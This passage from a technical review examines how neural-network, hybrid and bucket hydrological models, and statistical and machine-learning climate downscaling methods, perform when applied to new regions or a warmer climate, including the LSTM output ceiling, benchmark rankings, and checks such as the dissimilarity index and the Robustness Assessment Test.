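Recent tests have compared bucket models with neural networks. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, trained three kinds of model on data from 1960–1990 for 918 basins in and around the Alps, then tested them on the warmer years 2000–2023. One was an LSTM, and another was the bucket model HBV. The hybrid combines them, with an LSTM that sets the parameters of several copies of HBV. The results came out as ranges:

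| Model | Median NSE | Change in NSE from the cold to the warm period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

The LSTM lost the most accuracy in the warm period but was still the most accurate model. The hybrid "generalises better" in the sense that its score changes less, but the LSTM is still the better choice for a user who wants the smallest errors in 2000–2023. The gap between the two models narrowed, and the record can't show whether further warming would close it.

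Neural networks have done less well in other tests. Behfar, Booij and Nourani compared two bucket models with two kinds of AI model. The bucket and AI models could all simulate the response to rain, but the bucket models did better in the differential test. Bohl and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which LSTMs lost more accuracy than bucket models in climates wetter or drier than the calibration period.

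### A neural network with a ceiling

A neural network can also have a limit that doesn't show up in its test score. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on 1995–2005 data from 196 Swiss basins and tested them on 2010–2015. Their median NSE was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a hybrid of the same type as the one in the Alpine study. A selector using this score would choose the LSTM.

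However, the LSTM could not predict more than 73 mm of runoff a day for any basin in any weather. Runoff in millimetres is the day's flow spread over the area of the basin, so 73 mm a day from a basin of 100 square kilometres is about 84 cubic metres a second. The training data included 66 days above 73 mm, including a flood of 183 mm a day on a stream called the Chli Schliere in August 2005.

The limit follows from the way an LSTM calculates its output. The network has 64 units, and each unit carries a number c, its cell state, from one day to the next. Every day the unit computes:

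c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × g

h(t) = o × tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old state c remains, the input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the state the unit passes on. Each gate is between 0 and 1. The new information g is computed from the day's weather, the basin's attributes and the previous day's values of h, and it lies between −1 and 1. The hidden value h is o times tanh(c). Because tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, h also stays in that range, however large c becomes.

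The last layer of the network turns the hidden values into a flow y with a weighted sum:

y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

Training sets the bias b and the weights w, which then stay fixed. Since no hidden value can exceed 1 in size, no term can exceed the absolute value of its weight. It follows that:

y < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₄|

In an example with two units, b = 3, w₁ = 40 and w₂ = −30. The output approaches its upper limit of 3 + 40 + 30 = 73 as h₁ approaches 1 and h₂ approaches −1. If a storm only moves them to 0.9 and −0.7, the output is 3 + 36 + 21 = 60.

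The predicted flow also levels off before it reaches the ceiling. If the first unit's output gate is fully open and a longer storm doubles its cell state from 2 to 4, its hidden value rises only from 0.964 to 0.999, which adds 1.4 mm to the prediction.

### What the gates do in a one-day storm

Baste and colleagues measured how close the real network came to its ceiling. They took 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of the basins and replaced the recorded rain with design storms, the statistical estimates of extreme rainfall that engineers use to size infrastructure. These storms had return intervals of 50, 100 or 300 years and lasted one, three or five days.

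The LSTM's highest flow was 60 mm a day, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Raising the rain to 1,000 mm a day for several days did not increase the flow further. In the three basins with the strongest response, the 300-year one-day storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year one, but the LSTM's peak flow rose by only 6%, while the hybrid's rose by 51%. Across the strongest event in each of the 25 basins, the rain increased by 43%, the LSTM's flow by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%.

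Saturated cell states, which are so large that tanh barely responds to further change, explain only part of this. About 41% to 75% of the units were saturated in one-day design storms, and the share hardly changed as the storms became heavier. The gates often stopped the signal earlier. In most of these storms, the input gate kept new rain out of the cell state or the forget gate discarded most of the stored history. For example, if an input gate's weight on rainfall is negative, heavier rain closes the gate further.

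The equation for c also limits how much one day's weather can add to the cell state, even when the gates are open. Because i is less than 1 and g is between −1 and 1, that amount is always less than 1. A unit that starts from zero can therefore reach a hidden value of at most tanh(1), or 0.76, after one day of rain, whether 100 mm or 1,000 mm falls. After two days the limit is 0.96. This fits the finding that three-day storms saturated more units than one-day storms did.

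The hybrid avoids the ceiling because its LSTM only sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, and the flow comes from HBV's stores as they fill and drain. This LSTM also levels off in extreme storms, which limits the parameters, but extra rain still enters the stores and has to leave them. The hybrid's highest simulated flow was 144 mm a day.

None of this lowered the LSTM's score, since a ceiling causes errors only on days when the flow should exceed it. Days above 73 mm made up about 0.01% of the training data. A selector that compared the models only on heavy rain would also have chosen the LSTM, because on the 201 selected days with their actual rainfall, its typical error was 1.08 mm a day and the hybrid's was 1.22. Anyone with the trained weights can calculate the ceiling quickly, but ordinary model comparisons don't include that calculation.

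### Raising the ceiling

Training sets the weights, so in principle it could have made them large enough to reproduce the 183 mm flood. Baste and colleagues can't say for certain why it didn't. Floods of that size were so rare that fitting them may have made the model too inaccurate on ordinary days. Runoff may also form differently in an extreme flood, with much more water flowing over the surface, and the records contain errors.

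Larger networks and more varied data helped. The table gives flows in millimetres a day.

| Network | Ceiling | Highest flow in the design storms | Highest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Swiss basins | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss basins | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss and US basins | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The ceiling rose more than the network's predicted flows did. Even the largest network's predictions, with training data from 531 additional basins, stayed well below the highest flow in that data.

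Changes to the model's training and design were less successful. Giving extra weight to the largest error raised the ceiling to about 101 mm, but the flows in the design storms did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75. That drop alone would lead a selector to reject the change. A newer kind of LSTM, whose input gate is not capped at 1, had a lower ceiling, about 66 mm, and needs other steps to keep its calculations stable. Replacing tanh in the last step with a function that never levels off made the training unstable.

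### The dispute over extreme floods

LSTMs have done better in tests on real floods. Researchers train the models on data that excludes the largest floods, then score them on those floods. Baste and colleagues describe one such test on US basins, led by Frame and published in 2022. On the most extreme events, the LSTM beat one of two conventional models and was only slightly worse than the other. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid and an LSTM performed similarly in most cases, but the hybrid had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones and could produce higher peaks. A similar hybrid had a clearer advantage in a 2024 study by Song and colleagues.

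These results are consistent with the ceiling. An LSTM learns from many basins at once, so a record flood on one river may be well within the range of flows on others. The ceiling matters only for floods that are extreme compared with flows across all the training basins. The flood tests are also unrealistic, because in practice nobody would remove the largest floods from the training data.

Design storms avoid that problem, but they have no observed runoff to compare with, so the tests show that the LSTM and the hybrid disagree, not that the hybrid's flows are correct. The hybrid's flow rises roughly in proportion to rainfall because its stores drain in proportion to their contents. Hydrologists usually expect a larger share of rain to run off in heavier storms, as more of the ground becomes saturated, so the hybrid's flows may also be too low. Baste and colleagues also changed only the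 rainfall, leaving temperature and sunshine as recorded, and applied rainfall estimates for single weather stations to whole basins.

The ceiling doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. The Chli Schliere flood happened, and the network could not have reproduced it. The LSTM is the wrong choice for designing a spillway or bridge that must survive such a flood, whatever its NSE, though it may well be the right choice for daily forecasts on the same rivers.

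*EvoBench* (2026) trained ten data-driven models on US data up to 2010 and tested them against observed flows from 2011–2022. On days with flows above the 99th percentile, the LSTM's predictions were 34% too low and those of a Transformer, another neural network, were 27% too low. The US National Water Model's were only 13% too low, though its developers may have calibrated it on some of the test years. Flows above the 99th percentile occur on about four days a year, so most of these were not record floods, and a ceiling on predictions is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Training that minimises squared error can also pull predictions of rare peaks towards more common flows.

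The Transformer predicted the peaks more closely than the LSTM, but its performance differed the most between climates, with an NSE of 0.41 in dry conditions and 0.55 in wet ones. Automated selection based only on peak days would miss this weakness.

### LSTMs in a warmer climate

People studying climate change often want to know how much the flow will change, and an accurate model can get that wrong. In the Alpine basins, the observed mean flow fell by 4.6% to 9.4% between the cold and warm periods, but the LSTM simulated a fall of 8.5% to 12.6%. The LSTM also exaggerated the fall in high flows, while the hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed changes. A selector would choose the LSTM if it ranked the models by NSE, but the hybrid or HBV if it ranked them by simulated change.

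All three models lost more accuracy in basins where snow dominates than in basins where rain does, and by similar amounts. Bohl and colleagues conclude that the models need to better represent how snow builds up and melts.

*HydroTuring* (2026) tests models with artificial weather whose effects should follow from physics. One LSTM for flood forecasting passed five of the 11 tests that apply to runoff-only models. Its runoff correctly fell in a warmer climate, but by only 0.088 mm for every extra millimetre of water that the warmer air could evaporate, below the benchmark's minimum of 0.10. It missed this minimum with three of five random seeds for the artificial weather. The model also failed a test in which snow fell as rain instead, because its runoff changed by 8.4% of the rainfall and the limit was 5%.

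The model responded more strongly to warming when the testers also updated the fixed climate attributes in its inputs, such as a basin's long-term averages. The network had therefore learned some of its sensitivity to climate from differences between basins rather than from daily weather. A user who runs the model with future weather but keeps the old attributes will get a smaller predicted change in flow, and nothing in the output will show that the attributes are out of date.

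The Alpine LSTM responded too strongly to warming and the flood-forecasting LSTM too weakly, so users have no standard correction to apply. Bohl and colleagues cite work by Reichert and colleagues (2024) in which even the direction of the simulated change could depend on the network's hyperparameters and training basins. Wi and Steinschneider found that training on a wider range of basins made the response more realistic, but Reichert and colleagues found no such improvement. A search that picks hyperparameters by their fit to past flows can therefore determine whether a river's simulated flow rises or falls in a warmer climate, even though that fit does not show which is right.

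## Climate downscaling in new regions and a warmer climate

To project a river's future flow, hydrologists need local temperature and rainfall for the coming decades, which they can get by downscaling global climate models. Like river models, downscaling methods may have to work in a region with few measurements or in a climate outside their training data.

### How statistical downscaling works

A researcher starts with a period that has both coarse weather maps and fine-scale measurements. The coarse maps usually come from a reanalysis and show temperature, humidity, wind and pressure over a wide area. The researcher pairs each day's map with that day's local temperature or rainfall and fits a model that predicts the local values from the map. The fitted model then takes maps from a global climate model and produces a local projection.

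*Downscaling climate projections to 1 km with single-image super resolution* (2025) explains that climate models run freely and diverge from the observed weather. The researcher therefore can't pair the global model's maps with measurements day by day, so a downscaling model trained on real weather has to work on a different kind of input even before the climate changes.

Statistical downscaling assumes that the learned link between coarse and fine scales also holds in the new place or period. This is called the stationarity assumption. Suppose snow on the ground keeps a valley 3 °C colder than the coarse map shows. A model trained on snowy winters learns to subtract 3 °C. If snow stops settling there, the difference disappears, but the model still subtracts 3 °C.

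Two methods can also agree on the past and disagree about the future. Wang, Yadav and Ganguly (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Climate Downscaling Under Temporal Distribution Shift*, include two standard corrections in their comparison. One of them, BCSD, rescales the global model's temperature z to match the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the local record:

local temperature = μ_local + (σ_local / σ_model) × (z − μ_model)

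The other method, quantile delta mapping (QDM), ranks each future day by temperature among the global model's future days. It then adds the global model's warming at that rank to the local historical temperature at the same rank.

Suppose the global model's July days average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, local July days average 17 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and both follow a bell curve. BCSD and QDM then give identical results for the past, so no validation score from the past could help a selector choose between them. But if every July day in the global model warms by 4 °C, BCSD projects 5 °C of local warming and QDM projects 4 °C.

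### A simulated future as a stand-in for the truth

Nobody can yet check a projection for 2080 against observations, so researchers use simulations from a regional climate model instead. The model takes the weather at its edges from a global model and solves physical equations on a fine grid inside. Researchers train a downscaling method on the simulated past, then score it against the simulated future.

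Testing a downscaling method against a regional climate model's projections makes it possible to measure errors decades ahead, but only relative to that model. If the regional model warms the Alps too slowly, a method that copies it perfectly will make the same error and still get a perfect score.

The inputs for such a test can come from the regional model or from the global model that drives it. In the perfect framework, researchers average the regional model's fields onto a coarse grid. Inputs and targets then describe the same weather, so the test isolates the downscaling step. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) notes that the task is still uncertain, because the coarse fields contain incomplete information about local rainfall. In the imperfect framework, the inputs come from the global model. The two models develop different weather inside the region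 and have different biases, so the link between inputs and targets is harder to learn. Users who want to avoid running a regional model have only the global model's fields.

The choice of framework can change which method looks better. In *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict daily temperature over the Alps under both the perfect and imperfect frameworks. They used 1996–2005 and 2090–2099 for training and 2041–2050 for testing. With one global model, NorESM, the typical error was about 1 °C under the perfect framework and 2 to 3 °C under the imperfect one.

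When the network trained in the perfect framework was given raw fields from the same global model, its error rose slightly above that of the network trained on such fields. A selector that scored each network on its own kind of input would have chosen the perfect-framework network by a wide margin, which would have been the slightly worse choice for a user with raw global fields. After the monthly means of the inputs were corrected, the perfect-framework network had smaller biases than the other network.

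That correction requires a regional simulation driven by the same global model. Both networks had trouble with a new global model, for which no such simulation would exist. Adjusting the new model's inputs to resemble the old one's could make the result worse. In one case, the new model's inputs were colder, but the network already predicted temperatures that were too high. Warming the inputs would have raised its predictions further.

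Baño-Medina and colleagues still have more confidence in the perfect framework, because its networks relied on temperature and humidity near the target location. Networks from the imperfect framework sometimes relied on distant places, and the pattern changed with the global model. Earlier studies had recommended the imperfect framework because of its ordinary error scores.

### Rainfall in new regions

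Rain radars are common in Europe and North America but rare across much of the Global South, so users there may have to rely on a model trained elsewhere. Harder and colleagues designed RainShift to measure how much accuracy models lose in new regions. They trained models on 2001–2020 data from up to 12 data-rich regions, then tested them on 2021–2022 data from six other regions. For comparison, they also trained each type of model directly in the test regions.

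The comparison covered three types of neural network. A ResNet makes one prediction for each input, while the other two are generative and produce several plausible rainfall maps. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce maps that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The score averages the error over all predictions for an input, so for the ResNet it equals the mean absolute error.

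Almost all the transferred models beat simple interpolation of the coarse rainfall by about 30% to 50%. Models trained only on western North America performed up to 30% worse than models trained in the test region, and models trained on all 12 regions performed up to 17% worse. Harder and colleagues put the largest loss in the study at 37%. These figures exclude two failures of the ResNet trained on western North America. In West Africa its error was about four times that of a locally trained ResNet, and on the Tibetan Plateau it was numerically unstable.

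The table gives the errors of the GAN and the diffusion model in mm per hour, with the GAN first.

| Test region | Trained in the test region | Trained on western North America | Trained on all 12 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.077 / 0.070 | 0.075 / 0.091 | 0.070 / 0.072 |
| Amazon Basin | 0.180 / 0.171 | 0.179 / 0.173 | 0.167 / 0.170 |
| West Africa | 0.072 / 0.075 | 0.093 / 0.084 | 0.077 / 0.077 |
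| Horn of Africa | 0.053 / 0.054 | 0.055 / 0.054 | 0.054 / 0.056 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.025 / 0.023 | 0.027 / 0.028 | 0.025 / 0.027 |
| Melanesia | 0.272 / 0.275 | 0.326 / 0.295 | 0.272 / 0.284 |

In five of the six regions, the diffusion model and the GAN swapped rank when they were trained on western North America instead of on local data. When they were trained on all 12 training regions, the order reversed in three regions and the models tied in a fourth. Some gaps between the models are only 0.001 mm per hour, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Others are larger. At Cape Horn, the diffusion model is more accurate than the GAN when both are trained locally, but its error is 21% higher than the GAN's when both are transferred.

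A selector would compare models using scores from the training regions. Harder and colleagues report scores only for the six test regions, so their results don't show whether selecting on validation scores would have picked the right model.

Training on more regions clearly improved the results at Cape Horn and in the Amazon, where the GAN trained on all 12 regions beat the locally trained one, but it didn't consistently help in the Horn of Africa or on the Tibetan Plateau.

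### Models that had never seen mountains

In *On Global Applicability and Location Transferability of Generative Deep Learning Models* (2025), Harder, Lessig and colleagues divided most of the globe between 60°N and 60°S into nine subregions, combined these into 15 overlapping training areas, and trained a separate GAN on each area. They then tested how well every GAN downscaled rainfall in all nine subregions.

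The GAN beat interpolation in 12 of 16 transfers to new locations, in 11 of them by 23% to 43%. It failed completely in the other four. Excluding those failures, it typically performed 3% to 25% worse than when trained in the target region, and at most 46% worse.

All four failures involved models trained on low-lying land and used in mountains. The model trained on the subregion with Australia failed in three others, including those with the Himalayas and the Andes. The model trained on southern Africa failed in the subregion with the Himalayas. The inputs included a detailed elevation map, and neither model's training data included elevations anywhere near those of the Tibetan Plateau.

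The researchers trained some of the models again without the elevation map and the land–sea map. The table gives errors in mm per hour.

| Training subregion | Detailed maps as inputs | Error in the training subregion | Error in the subregion with the Himalayas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | 0.071 | 26.0 |
| Australia | No | 0.072 | 0.136 |
| Southern Africa | Yes | 0.075 | 0.549 |
| Southern Africa | No | 0.074 | 0.126 |
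| North America | Yes | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| North America | No | 0.081 | 0.092 |

The study tests only one type of network, so it can't show whether the ranking of different methods changes, but each pair of rows can be treated as a choice between two candidates. In the Australian pair, the version with the maps is better at home by 0.001 mm per hour, but its error near the Himalayas is about 190 times as large. A selector that kept the model with the best home score would choose it. These are test scores from 2021–2022, but validation scores from the two previous years would probably have differed just as little, so the choice between a usable model and a useless one would be close to random.

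The model trained on North America, which has high mountains, generally did better with the maps, both there and in other regions, so always leaving them out would also be a mistake.

The direction of transfer also mattered. Models trained outside the tropics worked reasonably well in the tropics, while models trained in the tropics lost more accuracy elsewhere. A single similarity score for two regions can't capture this difference, because it would be the same in both directions.

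An average error of 26 mm per hour is so far above normal rainfall that anyone who looked at the maps would notice. The typical losses of 3% to 25% are more likely to be silent failures.

### A warmer climate

The largest comparison of downscaling methods for a future climate is *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026). It covers 40 configurations of 21 model designs from 13 institutions, from a small neural network and boosted trees to GANs and diffusion models. The models use inputs on a grid of about 200 km to predict daily rainfall and maximum temperature on a grid of about 10 km over the European Alps, New Zealand and Southern Africa.

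Each design was trained in two ways. The first used only simulated data from 1961–1980, similar to training on historical observations. The second added data for 2080–2099 from a high-emissions simulation. The main tests covered 1981–2000 and 2041–2060 in the perfect framework. The organisers gave participants the inputs for the test years but withheld the answers so that nobody could tune a model to them.

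The table shows the simulated change between the two test periods in the hottest and wettest day of the year.

| | Regional model | Most models, past training only | Most models, past and future training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day | +2.3 to +2.7 °C | +1.5 to +2.0 °C | Within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the regional model |
| Wettest day | +7% to +18% | +2% to +8% | About 5 percentage points higher than with past training |

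Nearly all the models trained only on the past, including the highest-ranked ones, predicted too little warming in all three regions. Some got the direction of the change in extreme rainfall wrong. One neural network predicted that the wettest day in New Zealand would become 2.6% drier, while the regional model predicted it would become 18% wetter.

Adding the future period to the training data largely fixed the temperature problem but only reduced the rainfall problem. It also doubled the number of training years. Rampal and colleagues think this explains little of the gain, because most models did about equally well on 1981–2000 with or without the future data. The extra data also made the test easier, since the test period, 2041–2060, lies between the two training periods and the models no longer had to extrapolate.

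A method trained on observations can't use this remedy, because there are no observations of the future climate. A user can train it on a regional climate model's simulation of the future instead, but the method will then also learn that model's errors.

Rampal and colleagues treat their measured errors as likely lower bounds on the errors in practice. Their inputs came from the regional model itself and retained traces of its fine-scale weather, whereas users will have inputs from a global model with different biases. All the results also use the global model from training, and earlier work found that downscaling models could do much worse with a different global model. Real observations would also add noise.

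### Which rankings changed

For rainfall, the models ranked in largely the same order in the past and future periods, even when trained only on the past. For temperature, training only on the past led to large changes in the ranking. Some models rose from near the bottom to near the top on certain measures while others fell, and Rampal and colleagues call the pattern apparently random. These reversals mostly disappeared when training included the future period. The researchers describe the changes from scorecards and did not calculate how well the rankings carried over from one period to the other.

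The ranking of models may have changed less for the wettest day than for temperature because the models' errors were further apart. Errors in the wettest day varied almost tenfold across the 40 configurations, so a moderate change in each model's error would leave much of the order intact. Most models had similar temperature errors, and a small change was enough to reorder them.

The top choice could still be good when the rankings were unstable. One diffusion model, RCMGEM, came first or second on the combined ranking for both variables, in both periods and with both kinds of training. A selector that relied on this ranking in the past period would have chosen well for the future one. But RCMGEM takes 20 to 40 minutes per simulated year on a powerful graphics processor, compared with seconds for the fastest models. A user who lacks the computing resources for that has to choose among the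 other models, whose temperature rankings were less reliable.

The combined ranking also leaves out the error in the predicted climate change. The organisers excluded it because the changes in extreme rainfall were too noisy to separate good models from bad. RCMGEM therefore ranked at the top after training on the past, even though it underestimated the warming.

The usual measure of error can mislead a selector even without a change of climate. In CORDEX-ML-Bench, some models with a low daily error did badly on average conditions and extremes, and some with a high daily error did well. Suppose a weather pattern brings 40 mm of rain to a valley half the time and none otherwise. A model that always predicts 20 mm has a mean squared error of 400. One that predicts 40 mm or nothing at random, with equal probability, has a mean squared error of 800. A selector using squared error would choose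 the first model, which never produces a 40 mm day. This is one reason generative models did better on extreme rainfall than their daily errors suggest.

### When nobody can check the fine detail

Some studies report successful transfer to future climates based on a weaker test. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Neural Downscaling of Earth System Model Wind Fields*, trained a network on reanalysis winds from 1960–1999 and applied it to three global models without retraining. When they compared the results for one of these models with the reanalysis for 2015–2024, the network beat two versions of BCSD, much as it had for earlier years.

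The only possible check for 2070–2099 was to compare the downscaled wind trends with the global model's trends, and the two agreed closely. The network therefore preserves the coarse trend, but simple interpolation would too, so the agreement isn't evidence that the added detail is right or that the network is still better than BCSD.

The choice of methods to compare against also matters. In the critical review *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections*, Benestad (2026) warns that unsuitable tests and incomplete accounts of earlier work can make AI methods seem better than older statistical ones.

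### Attempts at repair

One repair changes the inputs so that a new region resembles the training region. Harder and colleagues tried this in RainShift with quantile mapping. Quantile mapping replaces each rainfall amount in the new region with the amount of the same rank in the training region, then reverses the replacement after the model has run. The method needs no fine-scale measurements from the new region.

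For the models trained on western North America, quantile mapping cut the ResNet's error in West Africa from 0.308 to 0.079 mm per hour and removed its instability on the Tibetan Plateau. But it made all three models worse at Cape Horn, where the GAN's error rose from 0.075 to 0.093. It also raised the diffusion model's error in Melanesia from 0.295 to 0.310. A user without local measurements couldn't tell whether quantile mapping would help or hurt.

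Domain adaptation changes the training instead. Wang and colleagues applied it to daily temperature over the United States in the imperfect framework, with 1951–2005 as the past and a high-emissions scenario as the future. Their network has an encoder, which turns a coarse map into a set of features, and a second part that turns the features into a fine map. During training, a small classifier tries to tell from the features whether a map comes from the past or the future. The training loss is:

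L = L_fine + α × L_class

L_fine is the squared error of the fine maps for the past, L_class is the classifier's error, and α is a weight. Training adjusts the classifier to lower L_class, while gradient reversal adjusts the encoder to raise it, which pushes the encoder towards features that look the same in both periods. The training uses future coarse maps, which a global model can supply, but no future fine maps.

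The table shows how much this reduced the mean squared error compared with the same network without adaptation.

| Global and regional model | 2006–2040 | 2041–2070 | 2071–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanESM2 and RCA4 | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| CanESM2 and CanRCM4 | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| EC-EARTH and RCA4 | 4% | 6% | 7% |

For two of the pairs, the gain was largest when the climate had changed most, a pattern that Wang and colleagues emphasise. But for CanESM2 and CanRCM4, the gain shrank as the climate warmed. The adapted network still made the hottest days too cool.

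Adaptation can also backfire if the relation between coarse and fine scales changes a lot, because making the two periods look alike hides a difference that the network needs. If the climate has barely changed, there is little to correct, so Wang and colleagues left out rainfall, whose distribution shifted only weakly in their simulations. They expect adaptation to help most with moderate shifts.

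Another repair in the same study applied QDM to the network's output. For 2071–2099, it lowered the squared error by 2% for the pair CanESM2 and CanRCM4 but raised it by 74% for the pair EC-EARTH and RCA4. A selector therefore also has to choose whether to use a repair, and a good result with one pair of climate models is only weak evidence that the repair will work with another.

Wang and colleagues describe the ranking of methods as stable. The adapted network had the lowest error in every period for all three pairs, but the order of the other methods sometimes changed. For all three pairs, QDM beat CDF-t, a related correction, in the first two periods and lost to it in the last. BCSD beat QDM throughout, and for CanESM2 and RCA4 its lead in squared error grew from 0.2 in 2006–2040 to 1.8 in 2071–2099. These comparisons are all between future periods, and the study doesn't give each method's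 score for the past, so it can't show whether a selector working from past data would have found the same order.

### Few tests of automatic selection

Most of this evidence is about downscaling methods and applies only indirectly to software that might choose between them. Few studies let a program choose a method and then compare its choice with the alternatives in a new region or climate.

Wang and colleagues used an automatic search to set up their network. The search trained candidates on 1951–1994 and scored them on 1995–2005 to choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. This kept the future data out of the selection, as a fair test requires. But they don't report how the rejected settings would have performed on the future data, so readers can't calculate the selection regret.

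The search also chose α, the weight on domain adaptation, by treating 1995–2005 as if it were the future. The real task was much harder, because average temperatures in the CanESM2 and RCA4 simulation rise by 6 °C between the training period and 2071–2099. An α chosen for a small shift may not be the best one for a shift that large.

The study also tested four other network designs on the future periods, using one pair of climate models. The chosen design had the lowest error in all three periods, and only two of the others swapped places in the ranking. This is mild evidence that the ranking of similar networks can hold in a warmer climate, although the search had tuned the chosen design on past data.

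In *Regional climate projections using a deep-learning-based model-ranking and downscaling framework*, Loganathan, Zea and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of which global climate models to downscale for Europe. Their system ranks 32 models by how close each comes to an ideal score on nine criteria, weighted by a neural network, and downscales the top-ranked ones. The ranking depends on how well each model reproduced the climate of 1985–2014, separately for each season and climate zone. A model can do well on that test and still warm too fast or too slowly later, and the downscaling method will then add fine detail to the wrong amount of warming.

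## Checks that warn before a model is used

Several checks can warn users that a selected model may not work in a new place or period. Most use only the new inputs, because users seldom have outcomes from the new conditions when they decide whether to use the model.

### Distance from the training data

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a check for models that predict across a map. They define a model's area of applicability as the places similar enough to the training data for its cross-validation error to hold there. To find it, the software calculates a dissimilarity index for each new case:

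1. Rescale every predictor, such as aridity or slope, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance to the model. For a random forest, this is the rise in error when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. Measure the distance d from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide d by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

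DI = d / d̄

The index is 0 when a training case has the same predictor values as the new case. It is above 1 when the distance from the new case to its nearest training case is greater than the average distance between training cases.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. The software calculates the index of each training case from the nearest case in a different fold, discards outliers and uses the highest remaining value as the threshold. A new case above this threshold is less like the training data than almost any case in the cross-validation, so the cross-validation error may not apply to it.

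Suppose a basin is 3.0 from its nearest neighbour in the training data and the average training distance is 1.5. Its index is 3.0/1.5 = 2.0, so a check with a threshold of 0.8 flags it. A second basin is only 0.15 from its nearest neighbour, so its index is 0.1 and it passes. But a long drought has changed how this basin responds to rain, so the same storm now produces much less flow. None of the predictors reflects this change, so the check misses it and the model overestimates the flow.

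Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe. For each map, they trained a random forest on 25 to 100 sample points and used it to predict an artificial variable everywhere else. The error inside the area of applicability was close to the cross-validation error on average, and the error outside it was much larger. In one case, with values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

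These tests suited the method because the artificial variable depended closely on the climate predictors and the same relation held across the whole map. None of them included a place like the second basin. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track the true error less closely when the predictors explain less of the outcome. A prediction with a high index can also be accurate, since a model can extrapolate correctly by luck or because the relation is simple.

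The area depends on how the user splits the data for cross-validation. In another simulation, 500 training points lay in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.019 and a small area around the clusters. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. A user who applied the low error to the large area would underestimate the error there.

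The index uses only the nearest training case, which might be an outlier. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training cases within the threshold distance.

The index also leaves out anything that isn't a model input. Li, Dey and Merwade (2025), in *Analyzing the effects of data splitting and covariate shift*, trained random forests and neural networks on 431 stream gauges in the Ohio River basin, using many random splits of the gauges. Performance was not robust when the training and test basins had different characteristics. Dam density, which was not a model input, was one of the characteristics that affected performance. A basin could therefore have far more dams than any training basin and still get an index near 0.

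In model selection, the check shows where each candidate's validation score applies, but not which candidate is best. Each candidate has its own area because the importance weights differ between models. If a basin lies inside model A's area but outside model B's, the user has reason to believe A's score there but not B's, though B may still predict better. The check would probably have helped with the downscaling models that learned from lowlands and failed near the Himalayas, because elevation was among their inputs.

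### Errors that vary with the climate

Where a river has a long flow record, hydrologists can look for a warning in the model's past errors. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical note: RAT*, proposed the Robustness Assessment Test for this purpose. It takes one simulation of at least 20 years and calculates the model's bias in each year:

bias = mean simulated flow / mean observed flow − 1

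It then calculates the Spearman correlation between the yearly bias and each of that year's temperature, precipitation and humidity index (precipitation divided by potential evapotranspiration). The model fails if any of these correlations is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose a model overestimates flow by 15% in dry years and underestimates it by 15% in wet ones. Over a long record the errors roughly cancel, so its average bias is near zero and it may score well. In a drier climate, it would overestimate flow in most years.

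The differential split-sample test checks for the same weakness, but it requires a new calibration for each period. The Robustness Assessment Test needs only one simulation, so it also works for uncalibrated models and models that take hours to run. The test years are usually part of the calibration record, which could hide some errors. To check this, Nicolle and colleagues recalibrated a model with each year left out in turn. The yearly biases hardly changed for records of 20 years or more.

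On 21 French rivers, the test showed much the same relation between bias and climate as the sliding ten-year windows used by Coron and colleagues. The GR4J model passed for all three climate variables on only six of them.

Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of robustness of hydrological models*, applied the test to 352 basins in France, Sweden and Denmark. They ran GR6J, a bucket model related to GR4J, in all of the basins. In Sweden they also tested S-HYPE, the national model, which divides the country into small sub-basins. In Denmark they also tested MIKE SHE, which simulates groundwater in three dimensions. The table gives the share of basins in which each model's bias varied significantly with each climate variable. Chance alone would give about 5%.

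| Basins and model | Temperature | Precipitation | Humidity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 352, GR6J | 28% | 16% | 18% |
| France (146), GR6J | 48% | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden (163), GR6J | 13% | 8% | 12% |
| Sweden (163), S-HYPE | 21% | 11% | 12% |
| Denmark (43), GR6J | 19% | 35% | 40% |
| Denmark (43), MIKE SHE | 5% | 21% | 23% |

Santos and colleagues reported an overall failure rate of 33% to 42%, depending on the model and the set of basins. Ordinary scores did little to reveal these failures. The models had a KGE above 0.7 in 329 of the 352 basins, so at least 76 of the 99 basins where GR6J failed the temperature test had a score most users would accept.

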